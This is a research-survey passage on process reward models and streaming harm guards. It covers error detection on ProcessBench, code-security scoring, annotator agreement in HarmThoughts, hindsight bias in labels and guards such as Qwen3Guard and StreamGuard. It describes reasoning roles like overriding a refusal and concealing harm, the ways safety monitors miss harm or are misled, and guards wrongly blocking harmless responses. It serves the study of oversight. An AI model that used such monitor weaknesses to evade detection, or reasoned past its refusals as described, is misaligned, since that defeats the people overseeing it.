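Best-of-N hides the difference because a PRM can score well by recognising correct answers. Zhang and colleagues found four PRMs that each gave their lowest score to the final step, which usually contains the answer, in over 40% of responses. They also tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that reached a correct answer through flawed reasoning. On average across the four subsets, a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located the error in 3.8% of these solutions, compared with 38.2% for the same base model trained on PRM800K. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) also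 treats judging answers and detecting step errors as different abilities that need separate scores.

To clean the continuation labels, Zhang and colleagues had a second model judge every step. They kept a solution only if the judge and the continuations agreed on which step contained the first error. This left about 40% of the 860,000 examples, and a PRM trained on them detected errors about as well as one trained on the full set with the judge's labels. The filter also cut a larger set from 3 million examples to 1.5 million. On the filtered data, hard labels worked clearly better than soft ones. The best rule was to label a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed, and stricter standards for a good step made the PRM worse. With this recipe, a 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench and a 72-billion-parameter one scored 78.3.

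### ProcessBench scores in 2026

PRMs have not moved far beyond that. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still finds Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, from the *Lessons* paper, strongest overall in its own comparison, and reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on pseudo-labels. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.8 for a 14-billion-parameter model, but its comparison leaves out the 72-billion-parameter PRM that scored 78.3.

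The highest score in either the *Lessons* or the GPRM comparison is 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini, a general model prompted to check solutions step by step. The model dates from 2024, so its score is best read as a lower bound on what prompted models can do now.

PRMs also raise a fair number of false alarms, which the average does not show. On Omni-MATH, the 72-billion-parameter PRM identified the right step in 65% of flawed solutions and wrongly reported an error in 21% of correct ones. For o1-mini, the figures were 75% and 8%. Cheaper training methods can still improve on a weak judge. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trained a PRM without human labels, and it scored 8 to 14 F1 points higher than a prompted judge, which struggled mainly to find errors in flawed solutions. Mathematical PRMs also do much worse on text optimised to fool them, which ProcessBench does not include.

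Unlike the usual step-level reward model, GPRM reads the steps that come after the one it scores. In an error analysis, GPRM without those later steps misplaced the first error in 37.6% of cases and located it correctly in 49.2%. With them, it misplaced the error in 15.7%. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues attribute much of the gain to detours, where a step looks mistaken until later reasoning uses it. A streaming guard can't use later steps because it has to decide before they exist. In a step-by-step search, GPRM needs another model to complete each candidate before it can score the next step.

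There is some evidence that the same model's skill transfers beyond mathematics. After training on mathematics, it located the earliest mistake in 54% of test cases from AI agents' attempts at household, shopping and research tasks, compared with 45% for a debugging method based on GPT-4.1. These tasks still have a definite goal, so an annotator can identify where an attempt went wrong.

Getting enough reliable step labels remains difficult, and *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this a central bottleneck. The paper instead uses models that send each token to a few specialised sub-networks, and treats the strength and steadiness of that routing as a sign of confidence in a step. PRMs trained on this signal matched or beat the alternatives in all 30 settings, but the tests again measured the quality of final outputs. *Efficient Process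 Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) did test error detection, and its automatic labels beat continuation labels on all four ProcessBench subsets.

### Security flaws in partial programs

Step scoring has also worked in programming. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) trained a PRM to judge a model's reasoning as it writes tests to expose bugs. On steps with human-verified labels, the PRM had a precision of 81% and a recall of 79%. Security is a closer parallel to harm because a security score marks danger, and a program can work correctly and still be dangerous.

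In *SecCodePRM*, Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM to score a program block by block as someone writes it. Their main labelling rule marks a block of a vulnerable function as vulnerable if the function's repaired version changed it, and as secure otherwise. Other labels come from human experts and from static analysers, which inspect code without running it. Functions that call the faulty one are also labelled vulnerable if the flaw endangers them. Where the researchers had no repaired version, they gave every block the whole function's label.

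The table gives the results on partial code. The last column is the accuracy of always answering "secure", calculated from the share of vulnerable blocks in each test set.

| Benchmark | SecCodePRM, F1 | Best prompted model, F1 | SecCodePRM, accuracy | Always "secure", accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 50.2 | 25.5 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| PrimeVul | 55.7 | 21.4 | 92.6 | 94.3 |
| ReposVul | 23.8 | 0.5 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

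SecCodePRM's F1 is nearly twice that of the best prompted model on SVEN and more than twice on the other two benchmarks, though all the prompted models were open-weight. Accuracy is a poor measure here because so few blocks are vulnerable, and a rule that never flags anything is more accurate than SecCodePRM. On SVEN, its precision was 45% and its recall 56%. In 1,000 blocks, about 58 would be vulnerable, and SecCodePRM would find about 33 of them, miss about 25 and wrongly flag about 39 others. Its warnings could usefully prompt a programmer to look again, but they are a weak basis for stopping a program automatically.

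Yu and colleagues also report an F1 for a fourth benchmark, PreciseBugs, but it is 90 in a table and 100 in the text. Neither figure is safe to rely on. Only 1.8% of the blocks in that test set are vulnerable, so an F1 of 90 or higher would imply an accuracy above 99%, but the table gives 93.9%.

SecCodePRM does better on whole programs, with an F1 of 72 on complete functions from SVEN, although that test only requires judging whether a function is vulnerable and covers just four types of flaw. According to Yu and colleagues, human experts can often locate a vulnerability after reading 40% to 60% of the code. They become suspicious when they see unchecked user input, then confirm the flaw when the program passes that input to a sensitive operation. Prefixes can evidently contain much information about security, even if current PRMs don't extract it very well.

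An off-the-shelf PRM without security training was poor at detecting vulnerabilities. Given pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions, Qwen2.5-PRM-7B classified both versions as vulnerable in 82% of pairs and classified both correctly in 3.4%, compared with 22.7% for random guessing. The same kind of PRM still helped choose among candidate programs. With one 7-billion-parameter code model, it raised the share of top-ranked programs that were both functional and secure from 33% to 39%, while SecCodePRM raised it to 43%. As in mathematics, success at best-of-N selection doesn't show that a PRM can find the flaw.

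Yu and colleagues excluded two datasets from training because the vulnerable examples were often about three times as long as the secure ones, so a model could have learned to detect length. Safety data may contain the same shortcut, since a refusal is usually much shorter than a harmful answer.

### From correctness to harm

Lightman and colleagues expected step scoring to have safety benefits because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed instead of relying on the outcome. They also wrote that nobody knew how far their results would extend beyond mathematics. Four features of mathematics make step scoring easier there, and anyone who uses results on correctness to predict how well step scoring can judge harm is assuming that those features are also present when judging harm.

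| Premise | Mathematics | Code security | General harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is a fixed standard | Yes | Mostly | Only relative to a policy |
| An error is local to a step | Mostly | Partly | Sometimes |
| Later steps don't change the verdict | Mostly | Partly | For information nobody can withdraw |
| Someone can check the final answer | Yes, on benchmark problems | Partly | No, a judge has to decide |

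Experts disagreed about many ProcessBench solutions, but further work could settle these disagreements, because the algebra is either valid or invalid and a reference solution helps to determine which. Code security has public catalogues of weaknesses and records of past repairs. It also depends partly on context, because an unchecked input is much more dangerous if outsiders can supply it.

Two people could agree on every medical fact in the medicines example and still disagree about how frank the leaflet should be if one has a hospital website in mind and the other an app for children. A developer can settle this by writing a policy, which gives step labels a fixed standard, but the labels then measure harm only under that policy.

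Even in mathematics, not every error is in a particular line. A miscalculation is, but ProcessBench also counts omissions as errors, such as missing conditions and missing justifications. A security flaw may likewise be a missing check, or it may involve several functions. SecCodePRM had its lowest F1 on ReposVul, which concentrates on flaws that span functions and files. This is weak evidence that such flaws are harder to detect, because under 0.3% of ReposVul's blocks are vulnerable and rarity alone lowers F1.

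Some harms occur in a single step, such as a slur or a complete dangerous instruction. Others build up over several steps that would be harmless separately, so how a developer should combine step scores depends partly on the type of harm. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that each step is correct, since one error is enough to invalidate a solution. Multiplying also suits a detector for dangerous instructions, since one complete method is enough to make an answer harmful. It works badly when every step looks slightly suspicious. Ten steps with a safety score of 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, so a long harmless answer can score worse than a short answer with one step at 0.70.

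In mathematics, a wrong deduction stays wrong whatever follows. GPRM's detours complicate this somewhat, since a step that looked like an error turned out to be exploration, but the later text changed the model's interpretation of the step, not the validity of its algebra. In code, a later check can make an earlier input safe if it runs before the program uses that input. For general harm, later text cannot change the verdict on a step only when the harm can be checked from the prefix alone, as with dangerous information. An annotator who stopped at the first alarming step, as PRM800K's labellers stopped at the first negative one, would reject the medicines trace at step 3 and never read the warning in step 4.

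The mathematical work relies on checkable answers throughout. Lightman and colleagues needed them to find convincing wrong solutions for their labellers, Wang and colleagues needed them to label continuations, and every best-of-N result depends on them. Code has a partial equivalent in tests and static analysers, which developers can run on a finished program, but passing them doesn't prove that the program is secure. For general harm, even the verdict on a finished response is the opinion of a person or a model.

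This weakens the consensus filter in particular. Suppose two sources of yes-or-no labels are each wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of the steps, and 6% of those shared labels are wrong. If they make the same errors, they agree on every step, and 20% of the labels are still wrong. In mathematics, one check compares continuations with a known answer and the other uses a judge to read the steps, so there is some reason to expect different errors. In the onset procedure for Qwen3Guard, language models make both judgements, so they could share a misconception about what is harmful, and their agreement would not reveal it. Using human labels for one check would make the agreement more informative, provided people can agree on those labels.

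## Whether annotators agree on harmful steps

Human labels can serve as an independent check only if two people usually give the same step the same label. Raw percentage agreement is a poor measure of this when most steps are harmless, because two people who rarely choose "harmful" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Researchers therefore usually report kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce.

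### Agreement beyond chance

For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of items on which they agree. The expected agreement pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same label frequencies but assigned the labels at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Suppose two annotators each mark 10 of 100 sentences as harmful and agree on 90 sentences. By chance, both would say "harmful" 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1) and both would say "harmless" 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The expected agreement is therefore 0.82, and

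κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44.

Here the annotators agree on 85 harmless sentences and 5 harmful ones, and each flags 5 sentences that the other doesn't. When one calls a sentence harmful, the other agrees only half the time. If half the sentences had been harmful, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80, so kappas from datasets with different label mixes are hard to compare.

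Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that agree, which is 3 out of 6 if four people split three to one. It averages these shares over all items and calculates chance agreement from the pooled label frequencies.

### Sixteen roles for a sentence

*HarmThoughts* (April 2026) provides the most detailed test of annotator agreement on harmful steps. It divides 1,018 reasoning traces from four open models into 56,931 sentences and gives each sentence one label, based on its role in the reasoning rather than its topic.

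| Group | Roles | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling safety | Overriding a refusal, reframing the request as acceptable, adding an empty disclaimer | 2.9% |
| Enabling compliance | Assuming a benign motive in order to help, adopting a persona | 2.1% |
| Executing harm | Planning the harmful task, supplying knowledge, checking it, working around obstacles | 60.5% |
| Concealing harm | Explaining how to avoid detection | 3.5% |
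| Preserving safety | Acknowledging a risk, proposing a safe alternative, citing a rule | 8.5% |
| Neutral | Assessing intent, weighing ethics, filler | 22.6% |

Twelve candidates took a screening test written by the researchers, and the eight who scored above 60% became annotators. They worked in two groups of four. One group labelled 359 sentences from seven traces and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.74. The other labelled 332 sentences from six traces and reached 0.80.

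If these 691 sentences had roughly the same mix of labels as the full dataset, two annotators would agree on about 21% of them by chance. The kappas then imply that a typical pair agreed on about 79% of sentences in one group and 84% in the other, which is good for a choice among 16 similar-sounding roles.

But the common roles largely determine these figures. Roles that disable safety or enable compliance account for only 5% of sentences, or about 34 of the 691. Annotators could have disagreed about every one of them and still agreed on 95% of the sample. Only three or four sentences would involve overriding a refusal. The study therefore gives good evidence of agreement on sentences that supply harmful knowledge, but very little on the rarer sentences that might give an early warning.

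A kappa over 16 roles also does not measure how well annotators agree on whether a sentence is harmful. Their agreement on harm would be perfect if every disagreement was between two harmful roles, but the kappa for harm would be only about 0.52 in the first group and 0.63 in the second if every disagreement was between a harmful role and a harmless one.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full dataset, guided by the definitions and 13 human-labelled example traces. The reported check compares how often each label occurs in the human and machine sets. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.035 bits, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). This doesn't show that Claude put the labels on the right sentences. If the two annotators in the worked example had each flagged ten sentences but none in common, their label frequencies would have matched exactly, giving a divergence of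 0 but a kappa of −0.11. A better check would be to measure kappa between Claude and people on traces that were not among its examples.

### How well detectors reproduce the labels

*HarmThoughts* tests several detectors that read a model's internal activations. It scores them by macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for each label so that rare labels count as much as common ones. The detectors scored between 0.70 and about 0.85 when they only had to separate harmful sentences from safe ones, but between 0.25 and 0.50 when they had to distinguish all 16 roles. The researchers conclude that coarse benchmarks can overstate how well monitors work.

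Part of that fall comes from the larger number of labels. A detector that guessed labels in proportion to their frequency would have a macro F1 of about 0.50 with two labels and 0.06 with sixteen. If the scores are rescaled so that guessing is 0 and perfection is 1, the best detectors score about 0.70 with two labels and 0.47 with sixteen, which is still a clear decline but a smaller one than in the raw scores. The best activation-based method had the correct role among its top five guesses about 97% of the time, so most of its mistakes were confusions among a few plausible roles.

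Prompted models did somewhat better on the 16 roles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.56 when given examples, although newer models may well do better. Fine-tuning helped more. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, reached 0.64 after training on the dataset. It chose the same label as Claude for 77% of test sentences, close to the estimated 79% agreement between people in the first group. This shows that a small model can learn to label sentences as Claude does, but it doesn't show that people would choose the same labels.

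This dataset can't be used to measure a detector's false alarm rate on safe traces, because it has none. The source collection had 4,358 traces, and the researchers excluded all 2,341 that were labelled neither harmful nor partially harmful. About 31% of the sentences in the remaining traces have a neutral or safety-preserving role, but all of them come from traces that contain some harm. A detector that only reacted to dangerous subjects could do fairly well on this data and still flag every sentence of the safety-leaflet version of the medicines trace.

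An earlier dataset has almost the opposite gap. Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025), in *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, collected 52,473 sentences of reasoning about harmful requests and had Gemini 2.0 Flash label them with 20 behaviours. Most of the final answers were safe, with a median harmfulness of 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The labelled data include no harmless requests, but the researchers tested a few separately. A detector for the behaviour "flag prompt as harmful" also responded to the opening tokens of these traces. The response usually faded as the model read more, but a guard that acted on the opening tokens would have stopped harmless work.

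### Where harmful execution starts

The role labels also show how a trace turns towards harm. *HarmThoughts* located the first sentence in each trace labelled with an execution role and examined the five sentences on either side. Twelve traces had no such sentence. In 70% of the others, the preceding five sentences contained neither a safety concern nor any attempt to disable safety or justify compliance. Sentences that disabled safety or justified compliance came shortly before execution in about 25% of traces from DeepSeek-R1-8B, compared with 16% from OpenThinker-7B.

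A monitor that looks for reasoning in favour of complying would therefore often give no warning. But this conclusion depends on where execution starts. Planning the task counts as execution, even though, by definition, a planning sentence doesn't yet supply the content. In one labelled trace, about a request for a scam phone script, the first execution label is on sentence 3 of 47. That sentence is only a plan to think through the elements of the scam. Its content score should be close to 0, so the first execution sentence can come well before the harm onset. Such an early start also leaves only two earlier sentences where a warning sign could appear, which may account for some of the 70%.

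Without safe traces for comparison, the patterns can't show how strongly a warning sign predicts harm. Even if a model assumes a benign motive shortly before many harmful plans, it might do so just as often before useful answers.

### Labels assigned with hindsight

*HarmThoughts* can label the same sentence as safe or harmful depending on what follows it. Its central example is a sentence saying that an activity is illegal and could lead to prosecution. This counts as risk acknowledgement, a safety-preserving role, if a refusal follows, but as performative safety, an empty disclaimer in the harmful group, if harmful compliance follows. Claude assigned these labels with access to the whole trace. If a PRM trains on them, the loss penalises it for failing to predict how the trace ends.

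Some roles require more hindsight to label than others. Under its longer definition, performative safety requires that the model has already decided to comply. If an earlier sentence states that decision, a PRM can use it, and the label doesn't depend on later sentences. A sentence that overrides a refusal usually contains a cue, such as a "but" that turns from the risk towards helping. A planning sentence has to open a topic that later sentences fill in, and otherwise it may be filler. Labelling a sentence as ethical deliberation requires a forecast of whether the deliberation could still end in refusal. Risk acknowledgement, performative safety, planning and filler together account for 28% of sentences, although the wording alone is probably enough to label most of them.

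The label counts suggest that Claude didn't consistently follow the rule that a warning's label depends on what comes next. Nearly every trace contains harmful execution, so most warnings should be near some compliance. Yet the dataset has 2,919 risk acknowledgements and only 678 instances of performative safety. Some warnings may come after the harmful material or before a partial refusal, but that seems unlikely to explain a ratio of more than four to one. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for a forged document warns that forgery is a serious offence, then immediately gives harmful instructions, yet the warning is labelled as risk acknowledgement. If Claude labelled mainly by wording, a PRM could predict the labels more easily from a prefix, but the labels would no longer match the definition.

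No published study appears to have measured how much hindsight changes human labels for harm. That would require showing one group of people only the prefix and another the full trace, then comparing their labels for the same step.

The closest evidence is about how well AI monitors find mistakes in physics solutions. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had eight models look for the first false step in 237 solutions to difficult problems. When the monitors saw a complete solution, they located the error exactly in 26% of flawed solutions. When they saw one step at a time with the later steps hidden, they did so in 20%. Hiding the later steps may not explain the whole difference, because the step-by-step version also asked for a verdict after every step, which gave each monitor more chances to raise a false alarm.

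A second experiment kept the solutions the same but varied what seven of the monitors were told about the correct answer. When monitors were told that a solution's wrong answer was right, the share of flawed solutions they flagged was on average 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer. In 177 cases, a monitor had found the exact error when it had no answer to compare. In 55% of those cases, it passed the solution after being told the wrong answer was right.

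Conversely, when Yeadon and colleagues gave the monitors sound solutions but told them a wrong answer was the correct one, the share of solutions flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the reasoning rather than the conclusion, even though the text of the steps had not changed.

A language model that labels harm could make the same mistake. It may label step 3 of the medicines response sinister if its input includes an ending that is a guide to poisoning, but responsible if the ending is a leaflet. This is an inference from a different task, and being told the correct answer is a stronger cue than reading the rest of a response. But *HarmThoughts* and Chacón Menke and colleagues both relied on language models for their large-scale labels. Chacón Menke and colleagues gave their labelling model the complete reasoning and the first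 five sentences of the answer.

More recent work on AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools, also uses hindsight. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) had a language model mark three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the policy, and the last step at which someone could still prevent the harm. Finding the third point requires knowing what happened later, which is reasonable for deciding when a guard should have acted. The first point is harder to label fairly, because an annotator who knows the outcome has to judge what someone without that knowledge would have noticed.

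Gu and colleagues' data also allow a test for this bias. For each unsafe run they generated themselves, they made a harmless version with the same goal and opening but one different detail, such as the recipient of a file or a permission. The two runs are identical until that detail appears, so labels based only on the prefix must be the same in both. Any difference between the labels before that point would directly measure hindsight.

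*JANUS* (2026) has 75,180 training examples based on unfinished agent runs. GPT-5.5 labelled each prefix as safe, unsafe or potentially unsafe, and also summarised what happened next. An unsafe label means that the prefix gives sufficient evidence that harm will follow. This is a sensible target for a forecast, but if GPT-5.5 had seen the continuation when it chose the label, it may have labelled prefixes unsafe on too little evidence. Collecting one label before revealing the continuation and another afterwards would be a simple precaution. The first label would suit a PRM, and the second a study of roles in complete traces.

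### Agreement on whole responses

Annotators can disagree about harm even when they see the complete response and don't have to guess how it ends. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that reason about both images and text. Three experts, each with at least two years' experience in AI safety, rated the request, trace and answer together as safe, potentially harmful or harmful. They first labelled 50 samples independently and discussed the ambiguous cases until they agreed. They then labelled a set of samples for which three AI models had chosen three different labels, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.74.

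The agreement of 0.74 is more impressive because the samples were difficult. But the experts had just spent time aligning their standards, so we can't infer how often people without that preparation would agree. The criteria were also fairly concrete. A response counted as harmful if it gave detailed guidance for a harmful act, which is easier to check than whether it was demeaning.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026) found much less agreement on harms related to disability. Four annotators with experience of disability judged 525 responses from three models, with two annotators per response. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.31 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.72. The annotators disagreed on 143 responses (27%), so their raw agreement was 73%. This is close to the estimated 79% in the first *HarmThoughts* group, but chance alone would have produced about 61% because there were only two labels and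 most responses were safe.

Annotators disagreed least about physical harm and stereotyping. Kappa was only 0.09 for pity and 0.18 for erasure (ignoring a disability where it matters), though both values are imprecise because each comes from about 30 responses. Kim and colleagues argue that the low values reflect real disputes among disabled people rather than vague instructions. This is plausible, since annotators used the same rubric throughout and a badly written one would probably have caused disagreement about physical harm as well.

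When the annotators rated the requests themselves, they ranked the harm categories almost identically (correlation 0.99), but their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4 on a five-point scale. They seemed to agree about which categories were worse but not about how bad each one was. If the same holds for steps, human labels could support a search procedure that only compares candidates, even if they couldn't provide a common threshold for a streaming guard.

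Tie-breaking also affects the final labels. A fifth person, who had expertise in testing AI systems but no experience of disability, settled the 143 disputes and judged 57 of the responses harmful. Kim and colleagues report that this person flagged fewer subtle harms than annotators whose experience matched the category. A dataset that kept only the final labels would not show that more than a quarter of them had been disputed.

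Step labels add another source of disagreement, because people may agree that something is wrong but not where. In a pilot for the physics study, six people labelled 18 solutions. Pairs agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was correct and 86% on whether the solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step. Allowing a difference of one step raised this to 64%. These raw percentages aren't comparable with kappas, but they suggest that agreement on a whole trace is a poor guide to agreement on the harm onset.

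Agreement on location can be much higher under favourable conditions. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators looked for the step that set off a chain of errors in a coding agent's work and reached a kappa of 0.73. These annotators were the paper's own authors, and they had a reference solution and could run the code. People judging whether reasoning is harmful have no equivalent of a reference solution or a way to run the code.

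### How a study's design raises kappa

| Study | What people labelled | Who labelled it | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HarmThoughts* | One of 16 roles per sentence | Eight people who passed a screening test | 0.74 and 0.80 |
| *CodeTracer* | The critical step in a coding run | The paper's authors | 0.73 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Three levels of harm per response | Three experts after calibration | 0.74 |
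| Kim and colleagues | Harmful or safe per response | Four people with experience of disability | 0.31 on average |

Screening explains some of the difference between these results. *HarmThoughts* used a test to screen out a third of the candidates, who didn't apply the taxonomy well enough. The remaining annotators already read sentences somewhat as the researchers did, so they were likely to agree with each other. Kim and colleagues instead wanted annotators with different experiences of disability, and each annotator tended to give the highest ratings to the categories closest to their own experience. Screening candidates against a single set of answers would have raised the study's kappa by excluding some of these views.

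Agreement also depends on which questions annotators are asked. In the physics pilot, annotators also rated each solution's coherence, but they gave the same rating 92% of the time, so the ratings carried almost no information. The researchers dropped that question, along with one about the type of error, and kept the two that had usable agreement. That was sensible for their purpose, but for harm, the questions that people find hardest may also be the ones that matter. A study could raise its kappa by asking only about explicit instructions, but it would not show whether annotators agree about rationalisation or contempt.

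Discussion helps annotators apply the same rules, and it can also tailor those rules to the examples they discuss. The *HarmThoughts* groups labelled their sentences independently before the final joint review, so that review didn't raise the reported kappas. But the researchers had developed the taxonomy by examining 691 sentences from 13 traces, and the agreement test used the same number of each. These were probably the same sentences, so the definitions would already have covered the difficult cases in the test. The kappa might be lower on new traces, especially from models that reason in a different style.

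Researchers can also raise agreement by removing disputed items. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people looked for the decisive mistake in each of 110 failed coding runs. In 24 runs, no two people chose the same step, and the researchers excluded these runs from the benchmark. The reported agreement covers the other 86. ProcessBench likewise discarded solutions on which too few experts agreed. Excluding disputed items gives a cleaner test of detectors, but it removes the cases where a deployed system would have the least human guidance.

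These practices are acceptable, and a PRM probably learns better from consistent labels than from labels based on each annotator's own standards. But they change what kappa measures. A kappa of 0.74 after screening and training shows that selected annotators can apply a set of rules consistently, but two careful readers without those rules might still disagree about which steps are harmful.

### Consistent labels for the wrong thing

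Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that a label measures harm. Suppose a policy told annotators to flag every sentence that mentioned a dangerous combination of medicines. They would agree almost every time, but they would flag safety leaflets as well as guides to poisoning. Kappa measures whether people apply a rule in the same way, so the rule's validity, meaning whether it captures the intended quality, needs separate evidence.

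Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, found a large gap of this kind in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. For the harmlessness part, workers compared two responses and picked the more harmful one, without a definition of harm. The other response became the preferred, "harmless" example. Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of these preferred responses and judged 43.7% harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to give a useful answer. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model had refused on safety grounds or explained why the request was harmful.

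The auditors devised these categories themselves, so other readers might get somewhat different percentages. But the problem can arise even if the workers made no mistakes. In many pairs, both responses were harmful, and the workers correctly identified the worse one. The error was treating the less harmful response as harmless. Step labels can have the same flaw. A PRM trained on pairs of partial solutions, like the one in *STAIR*, learns which of two steps is safer, but both may be dangerous.

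Chacón Menke and colleagues report no measure of agreement between people, but they looked for evidence of validity by comparing their sentence labels with the harmfulness of the final answer. Answers were 1.28 standard deviations more harmful when the reasoning contained sentences detailing a harmful method, and 1.45 less harmful when it suggested a safe alternative. Both differences are in the expected direction, but the labelling model had already seen the start of each answer, which may have influenced its labels. Repeating the comparison with the answer hidden from the model would show how much of the relationship comes from the reasoning itself.

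## Detecting harm in unfinished responses

Human step labels are scarce and contested, so most detectors of harm in unfinished responses learn from labels that other models assigned. Their developers often report detection rates above 90%, but a detector could do well on some of the tests behind those figures by judging only the user's request.

### Guards that score every token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard, released in September 2025, adds a small classifier to a Qwen3 language model. Its training labels mark where a response becomes harmful, which the Qwen team located using sampled continuations and a judge that read only the prefix. The team required 85% of the continuations to be unsafe or controversial because that threshold matched human annotations well in pilot experiments. The full-response version of Qwen3Guard judges the continuations, so the streaming version learns to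 classify harm as that model does.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* finds that streaming lowers average F1 by around two points compared with judging the finished response. For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, average F1 fell from 83.9 to 81.1 on English responses and from 87.1 to 85.0 on Chinese ones. These averages are slightly high because the report counts "controversial" as safe or unsafe depending on which gives the better result on each benchmark, and a deployed guard has to use one or the other. The comparison is still reasonable because both versions get the same advantage. A loss of two or three points is small for a guard that has to judge a response before it is finished.

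The Qwen team also tested the timing of the alarms. Annotators disagreed too much about the exact token where harm began, so they marked the first unsafe sentence instead. The team dropped responses on which the annotators still disagreed. In 86% of the remaining 813 responses, the guard's first alarm fell within the marked sentence. The guard did worse on 569 responses that included a reasoning trace, detecting the harm within 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words) in about 67% of them.

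StreamGuard, from April 2026, learns to predict a forecast score instead of the point where harm begins. Kavumba and colleagues tested it on the same 813 responses but counted an alarm as on time if it came by the end of the marked sentence. The 8-billion-parameter version was on time for 92.6% of responses, late for 2.5%, and missed 4.9%. By the same measure, Qwen3Guard's streaming version was on time for 89.9% and missed 7.9%. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% and Qwen3Guard 4.6% of harmless responses from the XSTest benchmark that share vocabulary with dangerous requests, or about 17 of 368 responses each.

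StreamGuard's miss rate, like its on-time rate, depends on which model wrote the training continuations. It was 4.6% with Llama 3 8B alone and 7.8% with Qwen2.5 7B alone. Results also depend on how the sixteen continuation scores are combined, which the standard version does by averaging them. Training on the highest score, which amounts to forecasting the worst sampled ending, raised on-time detection to 95.1% and the false positive rate to 6.8%. Training on the lowest score gave an on-time rate of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 4.1%. Developers can therefore get earlier alarms by training on the highest score, but this also stops more harmless responses.

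The Streaming Content Monitor is trained on labels that take much less computation to produce. In *From Judgment to Interference*, Li, Sheng and colleagues had a language model mark the harmful sentences in each response, then used a part-of-speech tagger to label the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. This labels every token without sampling, but a harmless verb in a harmful sentence gets the same label as the dangerous noun beside it. During training, the monitor also predicts the label of the whole response, and the loss penalises it for calling a response harmful without finding a harmful token in it. In their tests, the monitor reached a macro F1 above 0.95 after reading 18% of the response on average.

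### Checking one sentence at a time

A single token provides little evidence of harm, so *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking the response after each sentence. The application holds back each sentence until the guard has checked it, while the language model writes the next one. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds, usually less than the time needed to write another sentence, so the user barely notices the delay. If the guard recognises a harmful sentence as soon as it is complete, the user never sees it.

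SentGuard was trained on both complete and partial responses, with extra partial ones taken from around the first unsafe sentence. On WildGuardTest, adding partial responses to the training data raised the share of harmful responses caught within two sentences from 61% to 89%. Averaged over five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and flagged 7.41% of safe responses at some point.

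But "within two sentences" is measured from the start of the response, not from where the harm begins. If a response turns harmful in its fifth sentence, a guard that flags it in the second is counted as successful, even if nothing in the first two sentences justified the flag, while a guard that flags it in the fifth gets no credit.

### Safety scores for reasoning and search

*AURA* (Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) applies a PRM to everyday physical danger, such as answering a text message while driving. Given a situation and a question, language models wrote seven reasoning steps. The PRM labels each step for whether it follows from the earlier steps and whether it is safe in that situation. GPT-4o assigned the training labels using only the situation, the question and the steps so far, so later steps couldn't influence them. A second model then checked the labels, and the researchers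 discarded examples where it disagreed too much.

People checked 150 examples, but they rated the question and the whole response, not the individual steps. They most often rated responses "safe and helpful", while GPT-4o had labelled 45% of all steps in the dataset unsafe. Both sets of labels could be right, because a generally safe response may contain an unsafe step. But GPT-4o may have judged steps more strictly than people judged responses, and finding out would require human labels for the steps.

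The PRM had a safety F1 of 0.82 against GPT-4o's labels on a balanced test set. Four PRMs without safety training scored between 0.32 and 0.37, and the best general safety reward model scored 0.65. The PRM's F1 was 0.94 on the first step and 0.93 on the last, but only about 0.73 to 0.76 on steps 2 to 4, where a warning could still change the outcome. At step 1 the PRM has little input besides the situation and the question, so the high score there may mostly reflect how dangerous those were. Errors were also concentrated in cases of physical harm, where the PRM misclassified over 28% of sampled cases. It tended to miss implied danger, such as a suggestion to hike along exposed ridges in a thunderstorm.

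Despite these errors, the step scores were useful for choosing among responses. Llama 3.1 8B first criticised its own initial attempts, and the system then picked the best of eight responses. The share that an automatic judge rated at least as safe as the reference answers rose from 11% to 69%.

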